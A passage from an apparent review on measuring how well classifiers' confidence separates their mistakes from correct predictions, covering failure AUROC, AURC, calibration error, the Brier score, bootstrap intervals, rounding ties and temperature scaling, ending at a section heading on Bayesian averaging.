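Luo and colleagues, who train language models to rank their own answers by reliability, consider the heavy weight on confident mistakes sensible because a strict threshold would keep the confident answers. That reasoning is fair for a hospital that will act only on its most confident fifth of predictions, but such a hospital would learn more from the error rate in that fifth than from any area under a curve. AUGRC is easier to defend for judging the ranking as a whole. If the classifier is fixed, however, AUGRC adds nothing to failure AUROC, because the formula converts one directly into the other. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) checked this on its own results, and the formula matched the measured area to within 0.00001.

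An area under the curve cannot replace the error rate at the coverage a user will choose. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a referral rule that has the better area and is best at 50% to 70% coverage, but is worse at 80%. The far left of the curve deserves particular caution because the risk after one accepted prediction can only be 0 or 1, and *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns of convergence problems in AURC as coverage approaches zero.

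### Comparing classifiers

The last row of the table above shows why one can't compare the failure AUROCs of two classifiers directly. Suppose a second classifier ranks the same ten cases in the same order but also gets the tenth one wrong. This classifier is strictly worse, yet its failure AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.79 because the extra mistake is easy to spot. Excess AURC improves too, from 0.147 to 0.109. Only AURC and AUGRC get worse, as they should.

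Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) explain in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that each classifier makes its own mistakes and so has its own detection problem, which may be easier or harder than another classifier's. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* nevertheless describes AUROC as reliable for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the error rate. That independence accounts for differences in the number of mistakes, but not in how hard they are to detect.

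This matters for Bayesian methods because they usually change the predictions as well as the confidences. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) discusses ConfidNet, an add-on that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. ConfidNet had a higher failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on two image datasets, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the lower AURC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC as the main measure. Two years later, several of them helped propose AUGRC.

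Comparing failure AUROCs is fair when two scores rank the same predictions, for example when testing whether posterior spread identifies a network's mistakes better than its confidence does. A comparison of two different classifiers should report both accuracy and failure AUROC, with AUGRC or the full risk–coverage curve to show their combined effect.

AURC values from different papers have a further problem: the papers may not calculate the same thing. The ten predictions give all of these values:

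| Convention | AURC |
|---|---|
| Average of the risks at all ten ranks | 0.212 |
| The same, multiplied by 1,000 | 212 |
| Trapezoid rule from 10% to 100% coverage, divided by the width of 0.9 | 0.219 |
| Average of the risks up to 70% coverage only | 0.177 |

Jaeger and colleagues multiply by 1,000. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, use the trapezoid rule and divide by the width. AUGRC has the same difficulty. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, shows that adding up the values at each rank, without the trapezoid rule, gives a slightly higher area, 0.140 rather than 0.125 for the ten predictions. The difference is the error rate divided by $2n$, so it can change which of two classifiers scores better if their error rates differ.

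Some papers report AURC values without stating the range of coverage. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated one such study, which tested whether a language model's uncertainty during its reasoning predicts that its answer is wrong. Cochran therefore calculated AURC over the full curve and again up to 73.7% coverage. A simple measure, the entropy of the model's final answers, performed better than the original study's yes-or-no signal in seven of eight combinations of model and test over the full curve, but in six of eight over the shorter range.

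AURC can also depend on how the results from cross-validation folds are combined. Albzour and Lam split cell images into five folds and tested each with a model trained on the other four. The average AURC over the folds was 0.0045 for their best single model and 0.0022 for an ensemble that averaged two models. When they pooled the predictions from all five folds into one ranking, the values were 0.0072 and 0.0020. Pooling mixes confidences from models whose scales may differ, so a confidence of 0.97 in one fold may not mean the same as 0.97 in another. The ensemble had the lower AURC either way, by a factor of two when averaged over folds and more than three when pooled.

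### Significance is not size

Many papers report a significance test instead of any of these statistics. A common choice is Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two group averages by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_e - \bar{s}_c}{\sqrt{v_e / n_e + v_c / n_c}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_e$ and $v_e$ are the mean and variance of the uncertainties of the mistaken predictions, and $\bar{s}_c$ and $v_c$ are those of the correct predictions. Because the group sizes are in the denominator of the standard error, any real difference becomes significant in a large enough sample.

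Suppose one model makes 10,000 mistakes and 90,000 correct predictions, the uncertainties in each group have a bell-shaped distribution, and the average is 0.05 standard deviations higher for mistakes. Then $t$ is about 4.7 and the p-value is around two in a million, but the failure AUROC is 0.51, barely above chance. If a second model makes 20 mistakes and 180 correct predictions, and the difference is 0.4 standard deviations, the failure AUROC is 0.61 but the p-value is about 0.09. Comparing only the p-values would wrongly suggest that the first model's uncertainty separates mistakes from correct predictions better.

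Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2025) used a Welch test in this way in *SGPMIL*. Their Bayesian classifier cuts each microscope slide of tissue into patches and weights the patches by importance. The weights have a posterior distribution, so drawing several sets of weights gives several predictions per slide. On one dataset of breast tissue and one of prostate tissue, the standard deviation of these predictions was significantly higher for misclassified slides (p < 0.05). Lolos and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty estimates were "well-calibrated".

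The test supports only the conclusion that misclassified slides have more posterior spread on average. It can't establish calibration because it doesn't use the model's confidences. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every prediction but is right 70% of the time could pass the test if its tiny spreads were slightly larger for the mistakes. Multiplying every spread by ten would also leave $t$ unchanged. Lolos and colleagues measured calibration error separately, and that measurement is the evidence that bears on their claim.

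The result doesn't show good separation either. Lolos and colleagues report a p-value and box plots of the two distributions but no failure AUROC, so readers can't tell how often a misclassified slide has more spread than a correctly classified one. The test also doesn't account for how spread depends on the predicted probability, which can by itself produce a difference in spread between the two groups. Lolos and colleagues sensibly left out two other datasets because the model misclassified too few slides to estimate the variances reliably. The number of misclassifications is the main limit on every statistic in this section.

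### The number of mistakes limits precision

A test set with thousands of cases may contain only a few dozen mistakes, and the precision of a failure AUROC depends mostly on those. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation for its standard error in 1982. With $A$ for the failure AUROC,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_e - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_c - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_e\, n_c}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2 - A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1 + A}$$

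$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random mistakes both have lower confidence than one random correct prediction, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random mistake has lower confidence than two random correct predictions. These terms are needed because the pairs are not independent: a single very confident mistake spoils its pairs with nearly every correct prediction. For a failure AUROC of 0.70, the formula gives:

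| Mistakes | Correct predictions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.068 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 0.066 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| 80 | 720 | 0.034 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.021 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

With 20 mistakes and 180 correct predictions, the standard error is about 0.07, so the data are consistent with anything from weak to fairly strong separation. Ten times as many correct predictions would barely reduce it, but four times as many of both mistakes and correct predictions would halve it. The formula is approximate because it assumes a particular shape for the distributions, and exchanging the roles of the two groups lowers the first standard error from 0.068 to 0.054.

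Splitting the test by predicted class, as one should, leaves even fewer mistakes for each estimate. The earlier invented test of 1,000 patients had 30 false positives and 60 true positives. If the failure AUROC among those positive predictions were 0.55, its standard error would be 0.065 and the 95% interval would run from 0.42 to 0.68. That test would therefore be too small to show whether a doctor can use confidence to spot false positives.

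Some summaries depend on even less data. In Albzour and Lam's pooled results, the ensemble made no mistakes until it had accepted 72.8% of the images, compared with 18.3% for the single model. Each figure depends on where the model's most confident mistake ranks, and the models made only 25 and 31 mistakes among 917 images. If the single model's most confident mistake were a labelling error, correcting the label could raise its 18.3% substantially.

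### Bootstrap intervals and repeated training

The bootstrap gives confidence intervals for any of these statistics without assuming a shape for the distributions. One draws a new test set of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In a test of 200 cases with 20 mistakes, most resampled sets will contain between 12 and 28 mistakes, so the interval also reflects uncertainty about the error rate, which affects AURC, AUGRC and AUPR. To compare two scores, one should calculate the statistic for both on each resampled set and take the difference, because both scores often do badly on the same cases.

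The bootstrap has to draw independent units. If each patient contributed several scans, one should draw patients and keep each patient's scans together. Twenty mistakes from five patients with unusual anatomy contain little more information than five mistakes, so a bootstrap that draws scans separately will give an interval that is too narrow. If the question is how the model will do at new hospitals, one should draw hospitals for the same reason. This fails with three hospitals, because there are only ten distinct ways to draw three from three with replacement. Reporting the failure AUROC for each hospital would be more informative.

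Choosing between confidence scores also takes more labels than choosing by accuracy. Two models that make identical predictions have the same accuracy whatever the labels are, but their AUGRCs depend on where the mistakes fall in each ranking. Kuboyama studied how many labels are needed to know for certain which score has the best AUGRC on a full pool of 10,000 images. For pretrained image classifiers, it took 68% to 91% of the labels. Accepting any score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

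A bootstrap over test cases treats the trained network as fixed. Training the same network again from a different random start produces different mistakes and different confidences, and Cochran notes that resampling test cases gives no information about this variation. For example, the main result of the study Cochran repeated was that answers with the favourable uncertainty signal were right 21.9 percentage points more often than the others. Three further runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points.

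In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation by repeating several Bayesian and related methods 50 times, each time on a new random sample of training data. The worst case was a single network predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul, where one run had a 5.9% chance of landing within 10% of the average score over all runs. The scores of deep ensembles also became unstable at some training set sizes, while those of Monte Carlo dropout mostly became steadier as the data grew. These were regression tasks with a different score, so the figures don't carry over to failure AUROC, but they make it hard to trust a comparison based on one training run.

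Traub and colleagues accounted for both sources of variation. They drew 500 bootstrap samples of the test set and averaged each statistic over several trained networks, usually five. Jaeger and colleagues also used five runs for most datasets, but ten for a set of tissue images on which the results were volatile. Averaging hides how much the runs differ, so it helps to report the standard deviation between runs alongside the bootstrap interval.

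Bayesian networks add a smaller source of noise, because the predictive probability is an average over a limited number of draws. If the sampled networks' outputs for a patient have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 30 independent draws has a standard error of 0.018. Predictions that differ by less than that can change order when one reruns the same trained model. Repeating the draws a few times shows whether this noise affects the statistic.

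### Ties and rounding

Failure AUROC is well defined for predictions with equal confidence if each tied pair counts as half, but AURC can depend on the order in which the software lists them. If all ten predictions in the example had the same confidence, the AURC could range from 0.065 to 0.629. The fair value is 0.30, the average over all orders. Cochran approximates this average by breaking ties at random 50 times and averaging the results. Kuboyama gives an exact formula for AUGRC in which each prediction in a tied block gets the average weight of the block's positions.

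Ties are more common than one might expect, because computers store probabilities with limited precision. A network with several classes turns its raw scores into probabilities with softmax, which extends the two-class squeezing curve to many classes. If one score is far above the others, its probability can be so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. With two classes and the usual 32-bit numbers, this happens once the score is above about 17. Predictions with scores of 18 and 30 then have the same confidence, so their ranking is lost.

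Jaeger and colleagues noticed this when they tried to save disk space by storing scores as 16-bit numbers and the quality of the rankings dropped. They then found that the standard 32-bit setting was also affected. The worst case was a vision transformer, a type of image network, that classified 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly:

| Number format | Predictions with rounding errors | Failure AUROC (out of 100) | AURC × 1,000 |
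|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3 | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9 | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9 | 0.95 |

The network and its predictions were the same in every row, so rounding at 32 bits alone cut the failure AUROC from 94.9 to 85.9 and more than tripled the AURC. An older type of network, less accurate and less confident, was almost unaffected by rounding at 32 bits on the same images. The problem is therefore worst for highly accurate, confident classifiers, and it can make a new uncertainty method look better than plain confidence only because the new method avoids the rounding.

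Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the scores to 64-bit numbers, or shrinking them by dividing by a constant, before applying softmax. With two classes, one can instead calculate the probability of the class the model did not predict, average it over the sampled networks, and rank the predictions by that average from smallest to largest. Computers store numbers near 0 far more finely than numbers near 1, so 0.00000001 and 0.000000001 remain distinct even in 32 bits, while one minus either of them rounds to 1.

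## Can a calibrated classifier fail to separate its errors?

A perfectly calibrated classifier can fail to separate its errors. Suppose a classifier classifies 80% of patients correctly and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, but every correct prediction ties with every mistake, so its failure AUROC is 0.5. Failure AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, while calibration depends on their values, so a classifier can also rank all its correct predictions above its mistakes and still be badly calibrated. Calibration does, however, limit how well a classifier that makes mistakes can separate them from its correct predictions.

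### Measuring calibration

Formally, a classifier with confidence $c$ is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = t) = t \quad \text{for every confidence } t$$

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists this as the least demanding of three definitions for problems with several classes. Class-wise calibration requires the probability of every class to match its frequency, including classes the model didn't predict. Multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. With two classes, both mean that among patients with predictive probability $p$, a share $p$ are ill. That guarantees calibrated confidence at a threshold of 0.5, but the reverse doesn't hold, as Gupta and Ramdas's example of the two diseases showed.

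Few test sets contain many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Lane advises using this average rather than the bin's centre because the confidences may bunch at one end. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

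Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.96 and are right 90% of the time, and the other 400 average 0.75 and are right 72% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.048.

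Binning can make a classifier look worse or better calibrated than it is. In a bin of 100 predictions made at 0.8, the share that turn out right will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, so a small test can make a good classifier look miscalibrated. Wide bins can hide real miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual estimate as biased upwards, dependent on the choice of bins, and inconsistent, meaning that it need not approach the true value even with unlimited data.

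An accurate classifier can also easily achieve a low ECE. If it is right 96% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 1, its ECE is only 0.04, even though its confidence gives no information about which predictions are wrong.

### Which part of the Brier score measures separation?

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a mistake. Lower is better. If one groups predictions that have the same confidence, the score splits into three terms:

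$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} (c_k - \text{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} (\text{acc}_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\text{acc}_k$ is the share of correct predictions at confidence $c_k$, and $a$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is a calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the error rate, not on posterior spread.

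Resolution is the term that corresponds to separation. If predictions are right equally often at every confidence level, resolution is zero and confidence is useless for finding mistakes. The table compares four invented classifiers, each with an accuracy of 80% and therefore an uncertainty term of 0.16:

| Confidences | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
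| 0.8 for every prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for half, 0.9 for half, calibrated | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 for 40%, 1 for 60%, calibrated | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.52 for every correct prediction, 0.51 for every mistake | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The classifier in the last row completely separates its correct predictions from its mistakes but has the worst Brier score. A doctor who took its confidences literally would treat a prediction that is certain to be right as little better than a coin toss. Ten equal-width bins would also understate its miscalibration, because they would put confidences of 0.51 and 0.52 together. They would give an ECE of 0.28, whereas the true average difference between confidence and accuracy is 0.49.

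However, resolution does not depend on whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. If the last classifier gave 0.51 to its correct predictions and 0.52 to its mistakes, resolution would still be 0.16, but the failure AUROC would fall from 1 to 0. High resolution means good separation only if accuracy rises with confidence, as it does in any calibrated classifier.

Published values of resolution usually measure how well $p$ separates ill patients from healthy ones, not how well confidence separates correct classifications from mistakes. Lane gives the example of a data set split evenly between two classes and a calibrated classifier that outputs 0.8 for half the cases and 0.2 for the other half. Its resolution for the class is 0.09, which is better than that of a classifier that always outputs 0.5. But its confidence is 0.8 for every prediction, so its resolution for correctness is zero.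 The Brier score is 0.16 for both class and correctness, because the squared errors are identical with two classes and a threshold of 0.5, but it divides differently into the three terms. Assessing how well a classifier separates its mistakes therefore requires computing those terms from confidence and correctness.

The split needs repeated confidences. If every confidence is different, each group contains one prediction, resolution equals uncertainty, and reliability equals the entire score. Researchers can go back to bins, or they can use the fact that the reliability term is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the Brier score. To estimate this amount, they fit a recalibration on part of the test data, measure how much it lowers the score on the rest, and rotate the parts. Because the fitted recalibration will be imperfect, the estimate is too low on average,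 so it is useful alongside ECE, which is biased upward. Berta and colleagues build on this result and extend the method to the absolute differences that ECE uses. In two-class tests where they knew the true calibration error, their estimator was among the most accurate of 17.

The same result shows that even the best recalibration removes only the reliability term, leaving a score equal to uncertainty minus resolution.

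### How much overlap does calibration require?

Let $f(c)$ be the density of a calibrated classifier's confidences. A share $c$ of the predictions made at confidence $c$ are right and a share $1 - c$ are wrong, so the confidences of the correct and mistaken predictions have the densities

$$f_{\text{correct}}(c) = \frac{c\, f(c)}{a}, \qquad f_{\text{mistaken}}(c) = \frac{(1-c)\, f(c)}{1-a}, \qquad a = \int c\, f(c)\, dc$$

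Wherever there are predictions with a confidence strictly between 0 and 1, both densities are positive. The two groups must overlap there.

Take a classifier whose confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so $f(c) = 2$. Its accuracy is 0.75. The correct predictions have a mean confidence of 0.78 and the mistakes a mean of 0.67. Among 1,000 patients it gets 250 wrong:

| Confidence | Patients | Correct | Mistaken | Share of all mistakes |
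|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 110 | 90 | 36% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 200 | 130 | 70 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 20% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 170 | 30 | 12% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 4% |

Ten of the 200 patients classified with a confidence of 0.9 or more get a wrong answer, as expected of a calibrated classifier. If all 200 answers were right, the classifier would be underconfident.

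The failure AUROC that calibration implies can be worked out in the same way. Draw two predictions at random, with confidences $c$ and $c'$. The chance that the more confident one is right and the other wrong is the larger confidence times one minus the smaller, which equals $\max(c, c') - c\,c'$. Averaging this over all pairs, and dividing by the chance that exactly one of the two is right, gives

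$$\text{failure AUROC} = \frac{E[\max(c, c')] - a^2}{2a(1-a)}$$

For the evenly spread confidences, the larger one averages 0.833, so the failure AUROC is (0.833 − 0.5625)/0.375, or 0.72. The formula needs no labels, because a calibrated classifier's accuracy equals its mean confidence. A tester can therefore calculate the failure AUROC implied by a classifier's confidences and compare it with the observed value. A difference larger than sampling error would explain means that the classifier is miscalibrated. Agreement doesn't prove calibration, since many miscalibrated classifiers would give the same ranking.

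In a calibrated classifier, the gap in average confidence between correct and mistaken predictions equals the variance of the confidences divided by $a(1-a)$, which is resolution divided by uncertainty. Here the variance is 0.0208, so the gap is 0.0208/0.1875, or 0.11, which matches the difference between 0.78 and 0.67. A calibrated classifier can therefore separate its mistakes only if its confidence varies.

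If a classifier ranked every correct prediction above every mistake, each confidence level would contain only correct predictions or only mistakes. Calibration would then require a confidence of exactly 1 for every correct prediction and exactly 0 for every mistake. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so a calibrated classifier can achieve complete separation only by making no mistakes.

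The best it can do is to be certain of some predictions and to give all the others a confidence of 0.5. This produces a ceiling:

$$\text{failure AUROC} \leq 1 - \frac{1-a}{2a}$$

The ceiling on failure AUROC is 0.83 at an accuracy of 75%, 0.94 at 90% and 0.995 at 99%. If a two-class classifier with 75% accuracy has a failure AUROC of 0.9 in a large test, it must be wrong more than half the time at some confidence levels. Reversing its predictions at those levels would make it more accurate, so a failure AUROC above the ceiling partly reflects a badly chosen decision rule.

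### What recalibration does to the ranking

Recalibration uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's probabilities so that they match observed frequencies. If the adjustment is a strictly increasing function of confidence, the ranking of predictions doesn't change, so failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC stay the same however much the calibration improves.

The function has to be increasing in confidence, though, and many methods adjust $p$ instead. Suppose a model overestimates the risk of disease, and recalibration lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.7 for one patient and from 0.15 to 0.05 for another. The two values of $p$ stay in the same order, but the confidences change from 0.9 and 0.85 to 0.7 and 0.95, so the ranking by confidence reverses. Within each predicted class, the order would stay the same provided no patient crossed the threshold, which is another reason to test the classes separately.

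Temperature scaling avoids this problem when there are two classes. It divides the network's score $z$ by a positive temperature $T$ and converts the result to a probability. The confidence becomes $1/(1 + e^{-|z|/T})$, which increases with $|z|$ at every temperature. For scores of 2 and 4, the confidences are 0.88 and 0.98 at $T = 1$, and 0.73 and 0.88 at $T = 2$.

Temperature scaling can change how a Bayesian neural network ranks its predictions if it is applied before averaging over the sampled networks. Suppose two sampled networks give patient A scores of 4 and 0 and patient B scores of 1.5 and 1.5. At $T = 1$, the averaged probabilities are 0.74 for A and 0.82 for B. Dividing every score by 2 before averaging gives 0.69 for A and 0.68 for B, so the order changes even with two classes. To keep the ranking, one can average the probabilities first and then apply temperature scaling to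 the score that corresponds to the average.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order even for a single network. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with two inputs and three classes:

| Scores | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

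For the first input, two classes score the same moderate amount below the top class, and both gain probability as the higher temperature shrinks the differences. For the second, one class already scores almost as high as the top class, so its probability can rise only a little. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak because the order stays reversed at every temperature above the crossing point, about 1.7 in this example. How often swaps happen, and whether they help, has to be measured.

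Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin. This can improve calibration, but it gives all predictions in a bin the same confidence, so they tie. Using two bins on the calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidences would change the confidences to 0.625 and 0.875. The classifier would still be calibrated, but its failure AUROC would drop from 0.72 to 0.67. With five bins, it would drop only to 0.71. Isotonic regression has a milder form of the same problem. It fits a curve that never decreases, but the curve usually has flat stretches, which also create ties. Rabanser and Papernot nonetheless count it among the methods that preserve the ranking.

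Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling adjust each class differently, so they can reorder predictions freely. According to Rabanser and Papernot, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that these two methods and histogram binning consistently lowered failure AUROC. That paper proposes recalibrating only the probability that the prediction is correct, which reduces a problem with hundreds of classes to one with two.

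### Calibration and separation in trained networks

Rabanser and Papernot tested how much recalibration helps in practice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared four sources of confidence. One was the highest class probability from an ordinary network's softmax, and another was the same probability after temperature scaling. Self-adaptive training revises the labels of uncertain examples while the network learns. The fourth source was a deep ensemble of five networks. For the smallest of their three types of network, averaged over five runs, they obtained:

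| Source of confidence | ECE | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| Ensemble | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by 94% but left excess AURC, where lower is better, almost unchanged. The comparison isolates the effect of scaling because both rows use the same network and predictions. The ensemble had more than twice the calibration error of the temperature-scaled network but a much lower excess AURC. Ensembles also lowered excess AURC for the two larger networks, from 0.033 to 0.026 and from 0.031 to 0.026.

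Rabanser and Papernot attribute the ensemble's advantage to better ranking. That may be right, but an ensemble also changes the predictions, and excess AURC depends partly on accuracy. They acknowledge that training methods that affect both ranking and accuracy are hard to interpret. Reporting failure AUROC and accuracy for each row would have made the comparison clearer.

Their other experiment, which provides more direct evidence, trained a small network to predict from the classifier's internal features which of its predictions were wrong. On CIFAR-100, this network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew substantially during training for the softmax and temperature-scaled versions, but hardly at all for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. The ordinary network's features therefore contained information about its mistakes that its confidence did not reflect, and temperature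 scaling did not recover that information.

Rabanser and Papernot connect this to multicalibration, which requires confidence to be calibrated within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. Suppose a classifier always outputs a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 95% of scans from a new machine, which make up two thirds of the total, and on 50% of scans from an old one. The classifier is calibrated overall but not for either machine. Calibrating it for each machine would give confidences of 0.95 and 0.5 and raise the failure AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81. Calibration can therefore improve separation when it uses information about the input that the original confidence did not reflect.

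This distinction also helps explain an older dispute that Rabanser and Papernot describe. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration can make confidence worse for deciding which predictions to reject, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can make it better. The two findings are compatible because they concern different methods. Zhu and colleagues looked mainly at changes to training, such as label smoothing, which trains a network towards target probabilities slightly below 1. These changes produce a different network, whose ranking can be better or worse. Galil and colleagues rescaled the scores of already trained image classifiers with many classes, where rescaling can change the ranking slightly. Temperature scaling can't change the ranking of a single two-class network.

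In language models, too, better calibration can come with worse separation. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, had a lower ECE on school mathematics problems (0.026) than on trivia questions (0.181), but its failure AUROC was also lower on the mathematics (0.79) than on the trivia (0.86). The comparison is rough because the mistakes on one task may be harder to spot than those on the other. The model also answered 96% of the mathematics problems correctly, which makes a low ECE easy to achieve. Calibration and separation can also improve together. When Xie and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model further on examples of correct answers, its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its failure AUROC rose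 from 0.81 to 0.88.

Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026), in *ShadowTransfer*, report the opposite case, in which the ranking holds up when calibration fails. They trained networks to find shadows in aerial photographs of two American cities and tested them on a third. Their evidence is weaker than it appears because they ranked only the pixels that were truly in shadow, using $p$, the predicted probability of shadow. With a fixed threshold on $p$, the missed shadow pixels always have the lowest $p$, so even a useless classifier would separate them perfectly from the detected ones. The area under the risk–coverage curve for the true shadow pixels rose by 0.136 on average in the new city, mainly because the networks missed more of them.

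A useful confidence score and a useless one can have reliability diagrams that look the same. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, photographs of food with four possible answers for each. One confidence score was the number the model wrote when asked how sure it was, which was almost always 90%. The other was the average probability it assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. On clear photographs, both scores lay mostly between 0.8 and 1 and close to the diagonal, so their reliability diagrams looked the same. But the failure AUROC was 0.49 for the written confidence and 0.92 for the text probability.

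This illustrates the point well but is poor evidence about the model. It got 99% of about 100 clear photographs right, so both values depend on a single mistake. The 0.92 means only that this one wrong answer had a lower text probability than about 92% of the right ones. Ferdous gives a bootstrap interval of 0.86 to 0.97, but resampling can only repeat or drop the same mistake, so the interval can't show how other mistakes would rank. The results for degraded photographs are more informative because there were more mistakes:

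| Photographs | Mistakes per 100 | Failure AUROC, written confidence | Failure AUROC, text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Greatly reduced resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the three middle rows, the text probability separated mistakes from correct classifications much better than the other score did, although each row still contains few errors. In very dark photographs, this advantage disappeared, and both scores were also badly calibrated, each with an ECE above 0.6.

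Ferdous also tried temperature scaling. A temperature of 0.5, fitted on clear photographs, cut the ECE on them from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the very dark ones. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, here from 0.9 to about 0.99. This brought confidence closer to accuracy on the clear photographs, where the model was right 99% of the time, but moved it further away on the very dark ones, where the model was right only 22% of the time.

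## Does being Bayesian make the probabilities more informative?

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, so with two classes it can't change how predictions rank by confidence. Averaging over a posterior roughly divides each input's score by a different number, so it could improve separation as well as calibration. In published comparisons, averaging usually improves calibration, but it tends to improve separation only slightly and sometimes makes it worse. Graphical Bayesian networks have a different weakness, which comes from counting the same evidence more than once.

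### How averaging changes confidence

Suppose the sampled networks' scores for one input follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. (This $s$ describes the scores, before the squeezing curve $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns them into probabilities.) The predictive probability is the average of $\sigma(z)$ over the bell curve. It has no exact formula, but David MacKay published a close approximation in 1992:

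$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2 / 8}}\right)$$

The approximation swaps $\sigma$ for the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape and a simple average. For a mean score of 3, it gives:

| Standard deviation $s$ | Score divided by | Predictive probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.80 |
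| 5 | 3.29 | 0.71 |

Confidence falls because the curve is much flatter above a score of 3 than below it. Compared with a sampled network with a score of 3, one with a score of 6 gives a probability only 0.045 higher, while one with a score of 0 gives a probability 0.45 lower. Disagreement between the networks therefore pulls the average probability towards 0.5, but never past it in this approximation, because the sign of $m$ decides the predicted class.

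If $s$ were 3 for every patient, averaging would be the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.13. That might correct an overconfident network, but it would not change the ranking or the failure AUROC. Averaging re-ranks predictions only if $s$ differs between inputs. Suppose patient A has $m = 3$ and $s = 3$, and patient B has $m = 2$ and $s = 0.5$. The mean scores alone would give A a confidence of 0.95 and B 0.88. Averaging lowers these to 0.80 and 0.87, so A's prediction becomes the less confident one. This re-ranking helps only if predictions like A's are wrong more often than predictions like B's.

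### The case for averaging

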